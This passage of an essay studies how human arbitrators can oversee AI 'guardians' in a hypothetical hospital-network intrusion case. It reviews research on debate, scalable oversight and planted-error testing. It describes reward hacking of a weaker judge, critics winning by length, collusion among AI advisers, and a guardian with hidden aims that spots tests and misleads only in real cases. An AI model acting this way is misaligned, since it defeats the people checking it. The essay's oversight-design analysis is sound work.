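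Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, habitual decisions and make people think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. The others decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

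| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | 49% | 42% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to bad advice, but made no significant difference overall. The three steps did about equally well, so deciding first had no clear advantage over a 30-second wait. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. Arbitrators may therefore be tempted to drop a step that protects them from bad advice.

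According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, too much friction can overload people and make their work worse. A body that demanded written estimates on 40 minor points would probably get careless ones. One or two estimates on the questions that decide the case should take five or ten minutes.

A first estimate is also of limited use if the person making it knows very little. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants recorded a probability for each answer and then questioned a language model they knew was usually right. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Everyone made a first estimate,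 so the study can't show whether making one helped, but participants still did worse than the model alone.

The procedure fails if the file reveals the recommendation. The arbitrators will know that the network guardian referred the case, and can probably guess that it recommended disconnecting something. If the guardian also selected the logs, their first estimates will already depend on its selection.

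### Advisers who argue against each other

The advocates model is an economic argument for letting each side search for its own evidence. Researchers study the next step in experiments on AI debate, where two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than either system decides which is right. They usually compare the results with those of consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

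The best-known early result is from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judges hadn't, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers acknowledged that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, using AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all tasks when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random.

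Judges in the story experiment did not have the text, which is easier to make up for than being unable to follow the argument. Later experiments tested harder conditions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time with debate. AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs were correct 78.5% of the time.

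In the experiment on law, medicine and grammar, half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI was wrong. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the AI's answer had risen about threefold on average, compared with fivefold for the other participants. Reading both arguments may mostly have made people more cautious about the AI, since Recchia and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well participants distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The stated confidence of those who read both arguments was also a worse guide to their accuracy.

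*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment with human judges, which had 507 participants. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who dealt with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Debate helped, but the judges still did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

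Groups did better when their members voted independently. Weighting each vote by the member's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% afterwards. Arbitrators should therefore probably vote privately before they talk, though discussion may still be useful for writing the order or settling a question of values.

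#### When the judge is much weaker

Results are mixed for judges much weaker than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticise it, and a weaker AI judge whether it was correct. The judge's verdicts were better with the critic than under consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

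In the other two pairings, the judge checked less when there was a critic. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It seems to have treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but human arbitrators could easily do the same.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a model when a weaker judge accepted its mathematics. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training it to act as a critic as well kept the judge reliable for much longer. Without a word limit, though, the critic learned to win almost every case by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but risked cutting explanations that the judge needed.

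*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed across a wider gap in ability if each trusted system checked a slightly stronger one. The gap was 400 points on a chess-style rating scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as their opponent. Oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 9–14% for three other kinds of oversight modelled in the paper. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

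Debate can therefore help a weaker judge, but not reliably enough to settle a case about eleven hospitals by itself. It can be short, because Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and that rebuttals changed very few verdicts. Reading a 150-word critique takes about a minute, but checking it takes longer and requires someone who can look at the server.

### Staff with their own evidence

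The arbitration body could employ technicians and epidemiologists who collect evidence without going through a guardian. For example, a technician might copy a laboratory server's disk, or an epidemiologist might call hospitals for their case counts.

Suppose the network guardian's evidence makes an intruder 90% likely. The technician's examination would detect a real intruder 80% of the time and would wrongly report one 5% of the time. If she finds nothing, the odds become:

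9 × (0.20 ÷ 0.95) = about 1.9 to 1

If she finds no intruder, the probability falls from 90% to 65%. If she finds one, it rises to more than 99%. If she only reads the guardian's own dashboard, it stays at 90%, however carefully she reads. Finding nothing might persuade the arbitrators to disconnect two hospitals instead of eleven, though it doesn't alone show that they should overrule the guardian.

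Access to other information isn't enough by itself. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read an AI's answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Staff should therefore decide what to look for, and record what they find, before they read the guardian's conclusion.

The same researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people assisted by AI beat both unassisted people and the AI alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the AI didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, but a technician who has just examined a server still knows something the guardian could not have learned in training.

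If the arbitrators' staff check facts independently, a telephone call or a quick look at one server might take 20 minutes, a full disk examination several hours, and a survey of wheat fields several days. For a forecast, there may be no independent fact to collect. Staff would also need regular practice on ordinary cases, because they lose their skills if the guardians do all the routine work.

### Advice that isn't rewarded for winning approval

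Better evidence won't help arbitrators much if training has made a guardian good at getting its plans approved. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed that developers optimise advice for the results expected if people accept it, not for the chance that they will. The AI advisers he proposed would offer several options and describe the costs, benefits and risks of each.

Suppose a guardian can recommend either a plan that would do 10 units of good but has a 50% chance of approval, or one that would do 6 units and has a 90% chance.

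| What the training rewards | Better plan | Easier plan |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 50% | **90%** |
| Results, counting a rejected plan as zero | 5 | **5.4** |
| Results if people accept | **10** | 6 |

Rewarding the guardian for approval favours the easier plan, but so does rewarding it for actual results, because a rejected plan achieves nothing. Under either rule, the guardian gains from making its presentation more persuasive, an incentive that only the last rule removes.

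Some evidence suggests that the incentive matters. When Khan and colleagues selected a single adviser's arguments for persuasiveness, AI judges became less accurate. The same kind of selection made judges more accurate in debates, where it helped the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent.

Drexler's rule adds no time to a hearing, but it is hard to apply. Developers have to estimate the results of plans that nobody carried out, and asking people how good those plans look would reward persuasion again. Drexler also recognised that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. Government officials choosing a guardian to buy may prefer the one they find easiest to agree with.

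### Whether the advisers could collude

Opposing advisers offer no protection if they secretly cooperate. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that collusion is avoidable even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts individually. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and the table applies them to guardians.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Guardians before a tribunal |
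|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Often only two |
| Schemes that survive a defector | Schemes that one defector can ruin | Depends on whether the arbitrators believe the defector |
| Similar systems | Systems with different histories and aims | May share an underlying model |
| Free communication | Restricted communication | Need some contact to coordinate their remedies |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | One-off decisions with little visibility | Years of published rulings |

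Guardians do badly on most of these conditions. Drexler's argument concerns systems that answer questions, which developers can start fresh for each problem, whereas guardians have continuing jobs and will deal with one another again. The body should therefore use critics other than the guardians, such as models from several developers that each see only one case, have no contact with one another or the guardians, and keep no memory of the case.

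Five such critics, each with an independent 60% chance of exposing a false claim, would all miss it about 1% of the time. If they had the same blind spots, they would all miss it 40% of the time, the same as a single critic. Running them in parallel adds little delay, but the arbitrators would have five critiques to read.

Systems whose training gave them similar aims may cooperate even without exchanging messages, because each might work out separately that it should support the others. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, and their estimates assume that this doesn't happen. Drexler would respond by making the systems more varied, but it is hard to confirm that two models with different training data have different aims.

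A defector also has to be believable. If four critics support a plan and the fifth calls it a deception, the arbitrators can't tell from the count whether the fifth is honest or mistaken. They would have to check its claim, so Drexler's safeguard also depends on independent staff.

### Planted errors

Airport security offers a way to test whether people are still checking. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software displays a notice that the weapon was a test. If she doesn't, it records the miss for her supervisors. The tests also show screeners weapons often enough that they keep expecting them, which matters because people tend to miss more of what they rarely see.

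A testing office could check arbitrators' judgment by altering a recommendation before it reached them. The altered version might cite logs from the wrong hospital or leave out that a ward's ventilators depend on the network. If the panel approved it, the office would have to intercept the order before any hospital carried it out.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. If a panel misses a fraction *m* of errors, its chance of catching all of *n* independent tests is:

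(1 − m)ⁿ

A panel that misses 14% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 planted ones. So a panel that catches all 20 may still miss up to about 14% of similar errors, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Tests also lengthen the queue. Adding one planted case a day to the earlier panel's eight would double the average time to a ruling, from half a day to a full day, and 59 tests would take about two months. The office could suspend testing during emergencies, but then it would not learn how the panel performs under pressure.

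These calculations assume that planted errors resemble real ones. A guardian writes the recommendation that the arbitrators check, whereas an X-ray machine has no influence over what is in a bag. A panel that catches clumsy errors written by officials may still miss a misleading plan from a guardian that can predict what will convince the panel.

The testing office might also want to test the guardian by faking an intrusion and checking whether the guardian reports it honestly. A capable guardian could probably recognise many of these fakes. It might find that the supposed intruder left no traces on neighbouring machines, that the patient records were suspiciously tidy, or that such cases always arrived on weekday mornings. It could also compare an altered recommendation with the one it had sent. A guardian with hidden aims could then behave well in every test and mislead the arbitrators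 only in real cases.

Testers can remove some of these clues by reusing real cases whose outcomes investigators have since established and never telling the guardian about the tests. The guardian may still recognise a case it handled, so planted errors are a better test of the arbitrators' attention than of a guardian's honesty.

### Measuring the quality of overrides

A low override rate doesn't prove that arbitrators are rubber-stamping recommendations, as the last section explained. Setting a target for overrides would be worse than just tracking the rate, because arbitrators could meet the target by rejecting good plans. A better measure is the number of wrong recommendations they correct minus the number of right ones they overturn.

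In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, each of the 192 participants answered three questions that the AI had initially got right and one that it had got wrong. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, but their overall accuracy implies that they failed to correctly answer roughly 100 of the 576 that it had got right. On balance they made the AI's answers worse, although the 72 corrections alone might make them look like good overseers.

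In 20 of the 72 corrections, the AI switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation, so people didn't have to overrule it. In 40, they got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. An audit of arbitrators should similarly examine why they changed a plan, and the estimates they made before seeing the advice would help explain this.

The count should also reflect how much harm each decision prevents or causes. Suppose a panel corrects 15 errors that would each have caused 10 units of harm, but spoils five good plans, causing 40 units of harm each time. It has made ten more corrections than mistakes but done 50 units of net harm.

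Auditors know the right answer for planted errors, and a later examination of the server will reveal it for some real cases. They should sample approvals as well as overrides, because the errors the panel missed are among the approvals. They also need many cases. If 12 of 20 overrides turn out to be right, the panel's true success rate for overrides could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Auditing happens after the ruling, so it doesn't delay the case, but it can take staff away from the next one.

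For decisions about whose needs should come first, auditors can check only whether the members gave reasons and treated similar cases alike.

### The hospital case in one hour and in three days

Suppose a holding measure has contained the intruder for an hour, and the arbitrators must decide before it ends whether to disconnect all eleven hospitals. The times in this table are rough, invented estimates.

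| Remedy | Time it takes | One-hour limit | Three-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment before advice | 10 minutes | One estimate per member | New estimates as evidence arrives |
| Opposing AI advisers | 10 minutes or more | One short critique | Several critics, with time to check each claim |
| Independent staff | 20 minutes to several days | One call and one server | All eleven servers and separate case counts |
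| Advice trained for results | None during the case | Yes, if developers did it beforehand | Yes, if developers did it beforehand |
| Planted errors | About an hour each | Beforehand only | Beforehand only |
| Scoring overrides | Several hours | Afterwards only | Afterwards only |

If the members have an hour, they spend the first ten minutes reading the logs and writing their estimates, while a technician starts examining the most important laboratory server. They spend the next ten reading the two guardians' plans and a critique of each. The critic claims that the network guardian has overlooked the laboratory line, and the members have 20 minutes to check this with the technician and hear from the person who speaks for the patients. They then vote privately and use the remaining time to write the order. There is no time for rebuttals or a long discussion, but the experiments suggest that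 little is lost by leaving them out. If the technician can't reach the server, the members have little protection against a false claim from the network guardian, so they should probably choose the measure that is easiest to reverse.

If the members have three days, they might be deciding whether to keep the hospitals disconnected for another month. Technicians can examine every server, and epidemiologists can collect case counts by telephone and compare them with the disease guardian's. Models from different developers can criticise both plans, and the members can revise their estimates each evening. But an outbreak that doubles every three days grows by about 26% a day, so the members might reopen the clean laboratory lines on the first day and use the other two to decide about the rest.

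The epidemiologists could also run their own forecast from the telephone counts. If it differed sharply from the disease guardian's, the members would know that the answer depended on assumptions they could question. If the two agreed, both forecasts might still be based on the same mistaken idea of how the disease spreads, and three days would probably be too short to find out.
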